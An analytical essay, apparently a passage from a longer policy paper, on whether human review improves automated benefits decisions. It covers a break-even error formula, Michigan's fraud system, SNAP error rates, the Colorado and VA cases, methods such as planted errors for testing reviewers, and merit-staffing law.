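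Better evidence on accuracy therefore can't settle the dispute alone. It should matter most when the decision depends mainly on records, such as whether the clerk earned enough to qualify, and less when she and her employer disagree about who was to blame.

### If software made half as many errors

Suppose that software errs half as often as the best adjudicator on every type of claim. If the best adjudicator gets 4 in 100 decisions wrong, the software gets 2 in 100 wrong, which is 2,000 mistakes a year in a state that issues 100,000 decisions. Because the software is better on every type of claim, its average would not hide worse results than the adjudicator's in disputed dismissals. Most of the purposes of human review would still require a person, but few would require one to review every decision before it is issued.

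| Purpose | Does it still need a person? | Where the person could act |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Yes, for those that remain | Appeals and audits |
| Using discretion | Yes | Referred cases and appeals, then the rules |
| Giving reasons | Not to write them | Audits of notices, and appeals |
| Carrying responsibility | Yes | Approving the software and its limits |
| Showing respect | Depends on the view of respect | Before the decision, or on appeal |
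| Working fallback | Yes | Audits and a share of ordinary claims |

A reviewer who reads the same file as the software is now a weak safeguard. When they disagree on a yes-or-no decision, one of them must be wrong, and it will be the reviewer at least twice as often as the software. She helps only if she can tell when the software is wrong. On appeal, though, the claimant can bring new evidence, such as a text message from her shift manager. An auditor can also find new evidence, because she can spend hours on one claim and interview people again. Agencies need audits as well as appeals, since many people never appeal a wrongful refusal. Audits could also show whether the 2,000 mistakes fall mainly on one group, such as people who write poor English, which can happen even when the error rate is low on every type of claim.

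When a claim calls for discretion, there may be no correct answer for the software to find until someone decides a question such as whether lateness caused by a scheduling app counts as misconduct. A language model could propose a sensible answer, but if democratic authorisation matters, an accountable official should adopt it. She needs to do so only once, when the software refers the first such claim or a claimant appeals. The agency can then write the answer into its rules, and the software can apply it to everyone.

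Software can write the reasons too, but it could give a false explanation for a correct refusal, which would lead the clerk to contest the wrong point. Auditors can test for this by changing the fact cited in the notice and running the claim again. If the result stays the same, that fact probably didn't decide the claim, unless there was a second ground for refusal. The clerk may still want a person to answer her reply, and an appeal can provide one.

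Responsibility for the 2,000 mistakes shouldn't fall on someone who had two minutes to read each draft. The official who approved the software, set its limits and chose how many staff to keep had much more control over the outcome. She can answer for the system without seeing the clerk's file, as long as the agency also corrects the clerk's claim and pays the clerk what it owes.

Respect is the only purpose that might require a person to review every decision before it takes effect. A Jotwell review of Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* defends the idea that anyone who dispenses justice should also be subject to the law she applies. An adjudicator could lose her own job and have to file a claim under the same rules, but software could not. Reducing the software's error rate would not answer this objection to automated decisions. But most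 human review falls far short of what the objection calls for. An official who glances at a finished draft and never speaks to the claimant shows her little respect. If respect doesn't require a person to review every decision, a real hearing on appeal would do more for her than that glance, as long as she can get one quickly.

The error rate describes the software only when it is working, so it doesn't help when a supplier's servers fail, or when the law changes and the software applies the new rules wrongly to every claim. The random checks that Martin and colleagues recommend would help staff keep the skills they need to take over. But if an audit takes as long as a decision, a team that audits 2 percent of claims could decide only 2 percent of them without the software. Unless the agency pays for many more staff than it normally needs, it has to plan which claims staff would decide first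 and which it would pay provisionally.

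## When a reviewer makes decisions more accurate, and when less

A reviewer lowers the error rate when she corrects the software's mistakes and raises it when she changes decisions that were right. Three rates determine which effect is larger. The machine error rate, e, is the share of the software's decisions that are wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of those wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of the software's correct decisions that she changes.

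### The break-even error rate

Of all decisions, a share e starts out wrong, and the reviewer corrects ec. The remaining 1 − e start out right, and she spoils (1 − e)f. Review therefore changes the error rate by

−ec + (1 − e)f

and lowers it only if ec is larger than (1 − e)f. Solving for e, review helps only if

e > f/(c + f).

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the software's mistakes and wrongly changes 3 percent of its correct decisions. Her review reduces errors only if the software gets more than 0.03/0.53, or about 5.7 percent, of claims wrong. If the software gets 10 percent wrong, then in every 1,000 claims she corrects 50 mistakes and introduces 27, and the error rate falls by 2.3 points. If it gets 2 percent wrong, she corrects 10 mistakes and introduces about 29, and the error rate rises by 1.9 points, nearly doubling. More accurate software leaves her fewer mistakes to correct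 and more correct decisions that she might wrongly change.

| Catch rate | False override rate | Review helps if software errs on more than |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 13.0% |
| 50% | 3% | 5.7% |
| 80% | 3% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 1% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 1% | 1.2% |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of f to c, so halving false overrides lowers it as much as doubling the catch rate. A reviewer who already catches 80 percent of mistakes can't double her catch rate, but she may be able to halve her false overrides, for instance if the agency asks her to name the fact or rule the software got wrong before she changes a decision.

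A reviewer might also ignore the draft and decide each claim afresh. If she gets a share h of yes-or-no claims wrong, whatever the software decided, then c is 1 − h, f is h, and the threshold is h, so she helps only if she is more accurate than the software. If she is less accurate, she can still improve on the software's decisions, but only by changing one when she has a particular reason to think it wrong, not merely because she would have decided differently.

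### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every mistake equally. At a 2 percent error rate, review would break even if the 10 mistakes the reviewer corrects were, on average, about three times as harmful as the 29 she introduces. That could easily happen if the mistakes she corrects are wrongful refusals and the ones she introduces are small overpayments.

Agencies may not weigh the harms that way. Ho and colleagues note that states face no federal penalty for wrongly refusing food assistance, however often they do it. But according to Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, from October 2027 a state that misspends 6 percent or more of its food assistance money will have to pay part of the benefits itself. A state that sets up review to avoid this charge has much more reason to look for wrong payments than for wrong refusals.

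Review can make decisions more accurate for one type of claim and less accurate for another. The software in the earlier example got 1 percent of wage checks and 20 percent of disputed dismissals wrong, or 2.9 percent overall. That overall rate is below the 5.7 percent threshold, so review looks harmful. But the reviewer would cut the error rate on disputed dismissals by 7.6 percentage points, while raising it on wage checks by about 2.5. An agency should therefore apply the formula to each type of claim separately.

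c and f are not fixed either. A reviewer who finds a mistake in every fiftieth file has less reason to keep looking than one who finds a mistake in every tenth. Qi and Wang cite work by Bastani and Cachon showing that more reliable AI makes it harder to give people an incentive to stay vigilant. Haste can also lower the catch rate. If the software's error rate fell to 2 percent and the reviewer's catch rate fell to 20 percent, the error rate after review would be 4.5 percent.

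But a reviewer who trusts the software more should also overturn it less. If her false override rate dropped to 0.3 percent at the same time, review would lower the error rate by about a tenth of a percentage point. She would introduce few errors and correct few, but claimants would still have to wait for her review.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment fraud system is the strongest case for having a person check automated decisions. The often-quoted figure that 93 percent of its fraud findings were wrong comes from an early, partial review. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015. The construction unions' account, Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, reports that the early review covered 22,427 of those cases and found no fraud in 20,965.

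In August 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished reviewing 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85 percent of those. An investigator had taken part in the other 22,589, and the agency reversed 44 percent of those. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat.

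At an error rate of 85 percent, almost any reviewer would have helped. Even upholding or cancelling each finding by coin toss would have cut the error rate to 50 percent. The Michigan case therefore supports reviewing software this inaccurate, but it more strongly supports switching it off, as the agency did for automatic fraud findings in August 2015. It is little evidence for or against reviewing software that is right 98 percent of the time.

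The figures include only people who received a penalty, so they also can't show how many people the investigators cleared. If investigators received the same mix of cases that the computer decided alone, and upheld every real fraud, they must have cleared about 86 percent of the people the computer had wrongly flagged. But they may have cleared hardly anyone if the cases they received were stronger.

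Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency published the reasons for many of the mistakes its staff let through. By May 2017 it had rechecked about half of the cases involving staff and reversed 6,872 (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). In 72 percent of those reversals, the agency had spread a worker's wages evenly over a whole quarter. Suppose a man earned $5,200 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Averaging his wages over all 13 weeks makes it look as if he earned $400 in every week he claimed for, and so lied about being out of work.

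Averaging was the agency's practice, so an investigator who followed it would reach the same wrong answer as the computer. She would catch almost none of these errors however carefully she worked, and a second investigator would not have helped. The practice ended because the U.S. Department of Labor disallowed it. A reviewer who sees one file at a time would struggle to notice a faulty rule, but someone who compares hundreds of reversed decisions might see that most have the same cause.

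Another 15 percent of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. An investigator reviewing cases one at a time could have caught these errors, but only by looking for information outside the file.

### How often agencies are wrong already

Agencies make many mistakes without AI. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025) found that 44.5 percent of decisions to refuse, suspend or end food assistance were wrong or procedurally improper, up from 34 percent in 2019. A table from North Carolina's health department, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, puts the rate at 43.8 percent for fiscal year 2024.

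The rate also counts inadequate notices, so it doesn't mean that nearly half of the people refused were eligible. It still differed widely between states in 2023, at 9 percent in South Dakota and 87 percent in Alaska, although both administer the same federal programme.

Payments are more accurate. In 2023, about 16 percent of households receiving food assistance got the wrong amount, excluding errors too small for the federal government to count. The error rate by dollar value was 11.7 percent that year and 10.6 percent in fiscal year 2025, according to USDA (2026).

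These figures cover whole agencies, including their computers and the forms claimants fill in. State agencies caused 57 percent of the payment errors in 2023 and claimants caused 42 percent. Software reading the same incomplete form as a caseworker would often make the same mistake. But agencies caused 82 percent of underpayments, usually when the right information was available to them.

Agencies can also repeat one mistake across thousands of cases without AI. New Jersey's payment error rate rose from 6 to 36 percent in one year, and three-quarters of the errors fell in a category that covers arithmetic, reporting rules and special projects. Such a large jump in one category looks much more like a shared fault than thousands of caseworkers becoming careless at once.

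Ho and colleagues want agencies to measure people and software against the same benchmarks, to learn which is more likely to wrongly deprive someone of benefits. In review, the human error rate affects accuracy through h. A reviewer who decided payments afresh, with an error rate no lower than the whole system's 16 percent, would improve accuracy only if the software was wrong more often than that. An experienced reviewer should do better, but an agency can't assume she will be more accurate than the software just because she is a person.

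### Experiments with people and AI

Few rules on human oversight rest on evidence of this kind. Green surveyed 41 policies in 2022, 23 of them laws or proposed laws. The policies rarely cited research showing that oversight works, and those that did cite research mostly warned that people rely too much on algorithms. Even so, Green doesn't want governments to let algorithms decide alone.

An agency could test its own reviewers by estimating their catch rate (c) and false override rate (f). Auditors would decide a sample of reviewed claims again, then compare their answers with both the software's draft and the reviewer's decision. Good software makes few mistakes, so the estimate of c may be imprecise. In 1,000 claims with a 2 percent error rate there are only 20 errors, and if the reviewer caught 10 of them, her true catch rate could plausibly be anything from 28 to 72 percent. The agency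 may still be able to tell whether review helps. If her false override rate is 3 percent, then even with a catch rate of 72 percent, review reduces errors only when the software's error rate is above 4 percent. Since this software's error rate is 2 percent, review would add errors.

There is much more evidence from outside government. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites one decision task from the analysis in which the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. If those people corrected 30 percent of the AI's mistakes, they must have wrongly changed about 17 percent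 of its correct answers.

The effect of adding a reviewer depended largely on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination outperformed both by 0.46 where the person was stronger, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was stronger. The break-even formula predicts roughly this pattern, since a strong AI makes few errors to correct and a weaker reviewer more often overturns its correct decisions.

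These results might have been out of date, because most of the experiments used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall gain or loss. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely new studies, and found the same pattern. Across 1,955 measurements from 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 better than people alone. In the 171 measurements that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

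AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only a small part of their work, so some of the data may be wrong. The experiments also vary enormously, and many gave people advice on a task rather than a finished decision to check. The average therefore can't predict the result in a particular benefits office. Given that average, though, it is unwise to assume that adding a person to strong software makes decisions more accurate.

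Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it is relevant to review, where the person usually repeats work the software has already done. In a benefits claim, dividing the work would mean that software checks the wages and a person telephones the shift manager.

Occasionally a study reports enough to calculate how often reviewers reject correct answers and how often they reject wrong ones. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers answering fairly clear-cut questions followed 84.7 percent of a chatbot's correct answers and 58.7 percent of its incorrect ones. They therefore rejected about 15 percent of the correct answers and 41 percent of the incorrect ones. Even if they replaced every incorrect answer they rejected with the right one, their review would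 improve accuracy only if the chatbot was wrong more than 27 percent of the time.

How the software presents its work can change these rates. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes people checking factual claims on which an AI was unsure. Showing them the AI's verdict made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with no overall gain. Showing them only the AI's evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent on the claims the AI had judged correctly, and did not measurably lower it on the others. Evidence without a verdict therefore lowered f and left c about the same. An agency could try this with disputed claims by giving the reviewer the letters and the relevant rule first, and showing her the recommended decision only after she has formed a view.

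### The Colorado trial

The test closest to real claims-office work took place at Colorado's unemployment agency. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool that reads what the worker and the employer have written, suggests points to follow up, and drafts questions to send them. The tool doesn't decide the claim, and the adjudicator can edit the questions, delete them or add her own.

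Eight adjudicators worked through 200 old claims in which the worker had quit. Each claim went to four of them, two with the tool and two without. The adjudicators had the tool in alternate weeks, so the researchers could compare each person's work with and without it. One adjudicator was promoted partway through and didn't finish, leaving 788 drafts. Six quality reviewers and senior managers compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing whether a person, the model or both had written them.

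The tool saved an average of four seconds a draft, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.8). The quality staff showed no clear preference between drafts written with and without it (p = 0.37). Questionnaires became slightly longer, from 3.8 questions to 4.3. All eight adjudicators still called the tool useful, and half thought it saved them time, so an agency that relied on a satisfaction survey would probably have bought it.

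The quality staff also compared the model's unedited drafts with the questions the agency had sent when the claims first came in. They preferred the model's drafts in 54 percent of the 90 comparisons and the agency's questions in 31 percent, and rated the rest equal. With so few comparisons, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the two were equally good. If the difference is real, it is odd that the model didn't help the agency's staff.

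Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations. The eight adjudicators were not a random sample and may have been more expert than the people who wrote the old questions. They also had no backlog waiting, and the trial software put the relevant information on one screen. Or they may have taken more care because they were in a trial (the Hawthorne effect). All three are consistent with another result, that the quality staff preferred the drafts these adjudicators wrote without AI to the old questions by 56 percent to 26. The old questions were easy to improve on, and adjudicators with time to think did so with or without the model.

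In the trial, adjudicators improved the model's drafts. They sent a draft unchanged only 22 percent of the time and almost never discarded one, and the quality staff clearly preferred the edited drafts to the unedited ones (p < 0.001). But the editing took up the time that the drafting saved. The tool also brought two adjudicators, who said it often suggested topics they would have missed, up to the standard of their colleagues. That is promising for an agency training new staff, though it rests on two people.

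Llama 3 8B, a small model even by 2024 standards, wrote the questions. The researchers needed a model that could run inside the state's secure system because claimants' records could not leave it. A current model would probably write better questions that need less correction, but adjudicators might not spend less time editing them. The trial didn't measure whether better questions led to more accurate decisions.

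### Current models and eligibility rules

Newer models can apply some written eligibility rules very accurately when someone else supplies the facts. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested language models on parts of the UK's citizenship rules. On the English-language requirement, which applicants can meet in several ways, every leading model tested got all the cases right. The small, cheap GPT-5-nano got 48.8 percent right, about what guessing would score if half the applicants qualified. The researchers were comparing the language models with their own rule-checking software, so they had little reason to overstate the models' accuracy.

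A reviewer who reread the same facts could not improve on a perfect score and might introduce errors, but an agency that had bought the cheap model would badly need her. Even models on sale in the same year therefore differ too much for a single rule about reviewing "AI" decisions.

Software that makes no mistakes in n test cases could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/n (with 95 percent confidence). An agency would need about 300 cases without a mistake to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1 percent, and those cases would have to resemble its real claims. The citizenship test covered two isolated requirements with the facts already established, which is much easier than deciding a disputed dismissal.

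Benefit rules can be hard for people as well. In a trial, the developer Nava PBC gave 125 caseworkers from outreach organisations hypothetical client questions, some with a chatbot's suggested answers. Caseworkers without suggestions got 49 percent of these deliberately difficult questions right. The suggestions raised accuracy by an average of 40 percent, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, and helped most on the hardest questions. The researchers set the accuracy of the suggestions, from 53 to 100 percent, so the gain shows how caseworkers respond to advice, not the chatbot's quality. A caseworker who gets half of such questions right would be a poor reviewer of a chatbot that gets nine in ten right, unless it gives her a source she can check.

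Chohlas-Wood's simulation of food assistance treats mistakes in the file separately from facts missing from it. It assumes that AI flags 80 percent of the errors visible in a claimant's documents, such as wages that don't match a pay stub, and that a reviewer then corrects 80 percent of those, so together they fix 64 percent of visible errors. It assumes that a reviewer without flags fixes 50 percent and takes twice as long over each check. These figures are guesses, and the simulation leaves out false overrides, in which a reviewer makes a correct case wrong.

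In the simulation, the AI never catches a job that the claimant didn't mention, because nothing in the file points to it. A reviewer who only reads the file would usually miss it too. She could find it by checking recent payroll data or calling an employer, but that takes much longer.

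## How review becomes a formality

Reviewers need time to find errors, and output targets can reduce that time without anyone noticing. In the earlier example, eight reviewers spending 21 minutes on each claim could review only 800 of the week's 1,000 claims, and the rest joined a queue. They can meet a manager's target of 1,000 by cutting the time to 16.8 minutes per claim, or a target of 5,000 by cutting it to less than three and a half. No queue forms in either case, and the agency's statistics show reviewers keeping up with their work.

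### Fewer minutes instead of a longer queue

When the load exceeds capacity, Naito expects staff to skip some items or check each one less thoroughly, and therefore catch a smaller share of the errors. An agency learns only of the errors that someone catches, so the number it records can fall as its reviews get worse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and reviewers catch 50 of them when they have enough time but only 20 when they are hurried. The agency then records fewer errors when reviewers are hurried, even though the number that reach claimants rises from 50 to 80.

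Some evidence that this happens comes from the US patent office, where examiners get less time per application each time they are promoted. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions and found that they scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and that the additional patents were of below-average quality. To reject an application, an examiner has to find grounds, which takes work. Someone reviewing a drafted benefit decision has a similar reason to approve it, whether it grants or refuses the claim.

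According to NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*, VA staff who miss their output targets go on an improvement plan that can end in dismissal. The War Horse, a news site that covers the military, reports that VA now expects its top appeals attorneys to draft an average of four decisions a week, up from three. If working hours stay the same, that leaves a quarter less time for each decision. In a survey commissioned by the attorneys' union, which opposes the quotas, 93 percent said they no longer had time for a completely fresh review of an appeal. VA says the new quota reflects what its most experienced attorneys can do.

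### Too little time or too much trust

Review is nominal when an agency records it as done but the reviewer does not test the decision. A nominal reviewer is no more likely to change a wrong draft than a right one, so her catch rate equals her false override rate. By the break-even formula, she improves accuracy only if more than half the drafts are wrong.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is one possible cause of nominal review. It can affect reviewers even when they have plenty of time. Haste is another cause, and it can make review nominal even when no machine is involved.

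In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who use AI agents described both causes. Under time pressure, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output. After a run of successes, they also saw less point in checking. One participant looked at a few functions in a program and carried on without reading the rest. People often chose deliberately where to spend their effort, but some noticed only later that they had been checking less. These accounts are self-reported, and none of the participants was deciding benefit claims.

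The two causes call for different remedies. Extra staff give hurried reviewers more time, but may not help a reviewer who already has time and trusts the machine too much. The causes can also combine. Derek Debus, a lawyer who represents veterans, told NOTUS that some VA staff have an incentive to click "approve" because the AI has marked the claim as fine. He works outside the department, so he is inferring this from the decisions he sees.

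### Philadelphia

One of the best-documented cases of nominal review involved people checking other people's work. At VA's regional offices, one employee decides how disabled a veteran is, another prepares the payment and the letter, and a senior employee usually authorises the result. The senior employee should check, among other things, that the right person signed the application, the decision covers every condition the veteran claimed, and the date of the claim is correct.

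After a tip in July 2024, the department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) investigated one such employee in Philadelphia. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) reports that the employee authorised about 85,300 claims in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, 19 times the national average for the job. The employee spent an average of 4.7 minutes on each claim, compared with about 21 minutes for colleagues nationwide, and sometimes authorised about 150 in an eight-hour day. The claims took the employee fewer than 7,000 hours in total. At the colleagues' pace, they would have taken about 30,000 hours, enough to occupy five people full-time for three years.

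VA's computer system logs the documents each user opens. In the first half of 2024, the employee authorised about 15,600 decisions and opened about 17,700 documents, 91 percent of which were the written decisions themselves. Only 28 were claim applications, the forms that list what the veteran asked for, so the employee authorised nearly all of these decisions without opening the application.

Investigators drew 32 of the 15,600 decisions at random and found at least one error in 27, which projects to about 84 percent of the total. Most of the errors had not changed what VA paid:

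- Four of the 32 decisions had errors that affected money. In one, a private attorney with no authority to act for the veteran had signed the application, and VA overpaid about $14,300.
- Some had errors that could affect benefits later, such as a decision that ignored a veteran's claim for sleep apnoea.
- More than half had procedural faults, such as a wrong label on the electronic file, which did not directly affect anyone's benefits.

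VA OIG estimated that improper payments over the six months came to at least $2.2 million. Its central estimate was $11.8 million, but four cases are too few for that figure to be reliable. VA OIG also didn't audit other authorisers in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the 84 percent was due to the employee's speed.

The employee's mistakes included underpayments, but some social media pages for veterans praised the employee as a hero, apparently assuming that every mistake had overpaid a veteran. In Task & Purpose's *One VA staffer rubber-stamped benefits at 20 times the normal rate*, Jim Marszalek of Disabled American Veterans worries more about veterans who claimed five conditions and received a decision on four.

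Managers had known about the employee's speed for years. In October 2023, the district director told the Philadelphia office that nobody could physically authorise so many claims and do the job properly. The office's director replied that the employee handled mostly simple claims, with one to three conditions, which a supervisor had screened first. But only about 55 percent of the claims in early 2024 had three conditions or fewer, and the supervisor told investigators that not every claim had been screened. The office then set a limit of eight to ten claims an hour. That still allowed only six to eight minutes for each claim, and the employee didn't always keep to the limit.

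The office had a strong reason not to slow the employee down. Its managers' performance ratings depended partly on how many claims it completed, and the employee's work equaled 36 to 56 percent of the yearly goal. Without that work, the office would have missed the goal in all three years unless colleagues had taken over the claims.

VA's own quality checks scored the employee's work at about 96.9 percent in fiscal years 2023 and 2024. Quality reviewers generally checked three random claims a month, less than 1 percent of the employee's work. VA OIG attributes the misleading score to this small sample, but that can't be the whole explanation. Three claims a month for two years is 72 claims, and if 84 percent of the employee's decisions contained an error, about 60 of the 72 should have had one. The quality reviewers must have missed most of the errors or counted fewer things as errors. A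 VA OIG official told NOTUS that VA's reviewers use a limited checklist while her auditors look for any departure from law or policy, which is a reason to suspect the second explanation.

### What the software shows the reviewer

Software can weaken a review by changing what the reviewer sees, even if it doesn't make the decision. VA introduced its Automated Decision Support tool in December 2021. When a veteran files a claim for an eligible condition, the tool collects medical and service records, scans them for keywords and numbers, and writes a summary. It also checks whether the claim is ready for a decision and, if the evidence is too thin, orders a medical examination. A VA employee called a rater uses the summary when deciding whether military service caused the condition and how severe it is.

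The *VSO Toolkit FAQ* (2022) stresses that the tool does not automate the process end to end and that staff keep full discretion over decisions. KSL reported that the tool was handling about 50,000 claims a month by April 2026.

A rater can use her discretion only on evidence she knows about. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) examined 60 high blood pressure claims from the tool's first ten months. In 28 of them, the tool duplicated, misread or left out evidence in its summary. One summary listed oxygen levels as blood pressure and dated a reading to 1902, decades before the veteran was born.

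A rater can't spot a reading that the summary leaves out, though she might well spot one dated 1902. In another claim, a veteran had three blood pressure readings on the same day. One was high enough to justify a larger payment and two were too low, but the summary left out one of the low ones. The rater apparently used only the two readings on the summary and approved the increase.

Each summary carried a warning that it did not cover every source, but raters told the investigators that there was still a risk of relying on the summary alone. VA's reviewers had reported 100 percent accuracy for summaries that VA OIG found faulty, and a contractor later found faults in every summary it examined.

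VA OIG judged 16 of the 60 decisions inaccurate. It blamed the errors mainly on guidance from the project's managers that differed from VA's manual, rather than on the summaries. VA has improved the tool since then, and VA OIG accepted its progress in December 2025. But Jason Anderson, who rated claims until May 2025, told The War Horse that the tool was "hit or miss". He said that it sped up his work, but that he often had to find what it had missed. Raters who are behind on their targets have good reason to skip that search.

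VA has also considered software that would go further and propose a disability rating for staff to approve. The department told The War Horse that it had paused that project indefinitely.

### The argument over VA's error figures

VA and its critics disagree about whether the tool is making decisions worse. Besides the rise from 23 to 35 percent in the share of higher-level reviews that sent decisions back, KSL reports an increase in evidence-gathering errors. VA counted more than 66,000 in fiscal year 2021, just before the tool's launch, and more than 329,000 in 2026. A typical error was deciding a claim without a medical examination that VA should have ordered.

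VA attributes the fivefold rise in errors to a fourfold growth in requests for these reviews. That growth probably explains most of the rise, because VA records such errors only when a veteran disputes a decision. If the number of reviews also quadrupled between 2021 and 2026, errors per review rose by only about a quarter. When reporters asked VA's spokesman about the larger share of decisions sent back, he did not address it.

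VA also says its accuracy is improving, and cites a score of nearly 94 percent for individual medical conditions, from a sample that includes approvals and refusals. The War Horse gives a score of 84 percent for whole claims. The two figures are consistent, since a claim with three conditions would be entirely correct about 83 percent of the time if each had a 94 percent chance of being decided correctly and the mistakes were independent. Both scores are also compatible with the 35 percent of reviews that sent decisions back, because those reviews cover only decisions that veterans disputed. The score for individual conditions is the highest in two years, but it was close to 97 percent in spring 2022.

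All these scores depend on what counts as an error. Military Times' *Errors in disability cases for ‘painful scars’ resulted in overpayment* (2026) covers an audit that projected at least one error in about 38 percent of decisions on painful scars. VA objected that only seven of the 60 errors found led to a wrong payment, or about 0.015 percent of all the decisions. But VA divided the seven by all 47,300 decisions, although the auditors had looked at only 130. Dividing by 130 gives about 5 percent, still far below 38.

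The published figures mix human and automated mistakes, and they don't separate claims the tool handled from claims it didn't, so it's impossible to tell from them whether the tool caused any of the increase in errors. While VA was expanding the tool, it was training thousands of new claims processors and applying the 2022 law on toxic exposure. Any of these changes could have led to more errors. VA could learn more from its own records, because it added medical conditions to the tool at different times. If the tool causes errors, the share of decisions sent back should rise for each condition after the tool starts to cover it, compared with conditions it doesn't yet cover.

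### How to tell whether a review is real

The law has tests for whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision, but an agency also needs to know whether its reviewers would catch a mistake. *Looks Fine to Me* found no single behaviour that consistently indicated good or bad oversight, so an agency should combine several measures.

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect. A reviewer's average being far below that of colleagues with similar claims is a reason to investigate. A long average proves little, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else.

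Records of which documents a reviewer opened are more informative than review speed. VA had these records for the Philadelphia employee, but two internal inquiries in 2024 examined the employee's speed without consulting them. An agency can list the documents each check requires and count how often reviewers open them. If a rater works from a software summary, the agency can see whether she also opens the records the software didn't search. If she never opened a document, she can't have checked it, though opening it doesn't prove that she read it.

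A reviewer also needs the knowledge and authority to overrule a decision. In its reply to VA OIG, VA pointed out that senior employees like the one in Philadelphia have no training in evaluating disabilities. Even if they spend 21 minutes on a claim, they can check signatures and dates but not the medical judgement. And a reviewer who has formal authority has a reason not to use it if the claims she sends back don't count towards her output target.

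Override rates are easy to misread. If software gets 2 percent of claims wrong, a reviewer who catches half of those mistakes and changes 3 percent of the correct decisions will override about 3.9 percent of all claims. A reviewer whose work was worthless because she overrode claims at random could have the same rate.

VA staff often override the rule-based software they use to rate disabilities. VA OIG's *Review of VBA’s Process for System Overrides* (2026) estimates that they did so 50,800 times in six months of 2024. Most of the overrides were justified. But among those that ordered a repeat medical examination or rated the same symptoms twice, 37 percent were unwarranted or lacked a valid explanation. VA had dropped routine checks of overrides by July 2020. FedScoop's *VA OIG: Improper overrides on disability claims software cause overpayment* adds that managers and quality teams weren't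 using the software's tools for checking overrides, and some staff didn't know the tools existed. An override rate is useful only if someone re-examines samples of both the decisions that reviewers changed and those they accepted.

The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant errors. The agency mixes drafts it knows are wrong with the real ones and counts how many the reviewers correct. If they correct 50 out of 100, their true catch rate is probably between 40 and 60 percent. At a 2 percent error rate, 1,000 real claims would contain only about 20 errors, which would give a much less precise estimate. The planted errors have to resemble the software's real mistakes, including missing evidence, and the agency must remove the planted claims before they lead to any payments or notices.

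Planted errors can also help separate haste from automation bias. An agency could plant similar errors in a normal week and in a week when reviewers have half as many claims. If reviewers catch more errors in the lighter week, they were probably overloaded. If they don't, the agency could repeat the test with the software's recommendation hidden. A higher catch rate would then suggest that reviewers had been trusting the software too much. If the rate stayed low, they might need better training or more evidence than the file contains.

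## What the law requires people to do

Many laws require a person to take part in a decision whether or not that person improves it. An agency could therefore test its reviewers with planted errors, find that they catch almost none, and still have to keep them. Some laws require a person to decide every claim, while others allow full automation where the law leaves no room for judgement. Others require someone who can step in, a review if the claimant asks for one, or evidence that the system works. More accurate software makes only some of these duties lighter.

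### A person must decide

Merit staffing is the main US rule of this kind, and it began as a rule about who got government jobs. The Social Security Act of 1935 created the federal framework for unemployment insurance but let states hire whomever they liked. Reports of late payments and political appointments followed, and in 1939 Congress required states to hire on merit. According to Ho and colleagues, the requirement was meant to attract capable staff to a complex programme and keep them in their jobs when an election changed the government.

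To decide which jobs the rule covered, federal officials then borrowed a test from government contracting. Public employees must do work that is "inherently governmental", which includes decisions that significantly affect a person's life, liberty or property. Contractors may do the rest. One commentator quoted by Ho and colleagues thought the term was extremely hard to define.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 12-01, Change 2* (2021) applies this test to unemployment claims. Under it, only merit staff may advise claimants on their own cases, analyse facts to reach a decision, make the decision, or supervise the people who do any of these tasks. On a plain reading, the letter bars software from deciding even whether a claimant looked for work last week. But the department's 2012 handbook accepts automated decisions on that question when the facts lead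 to only one conclusion.

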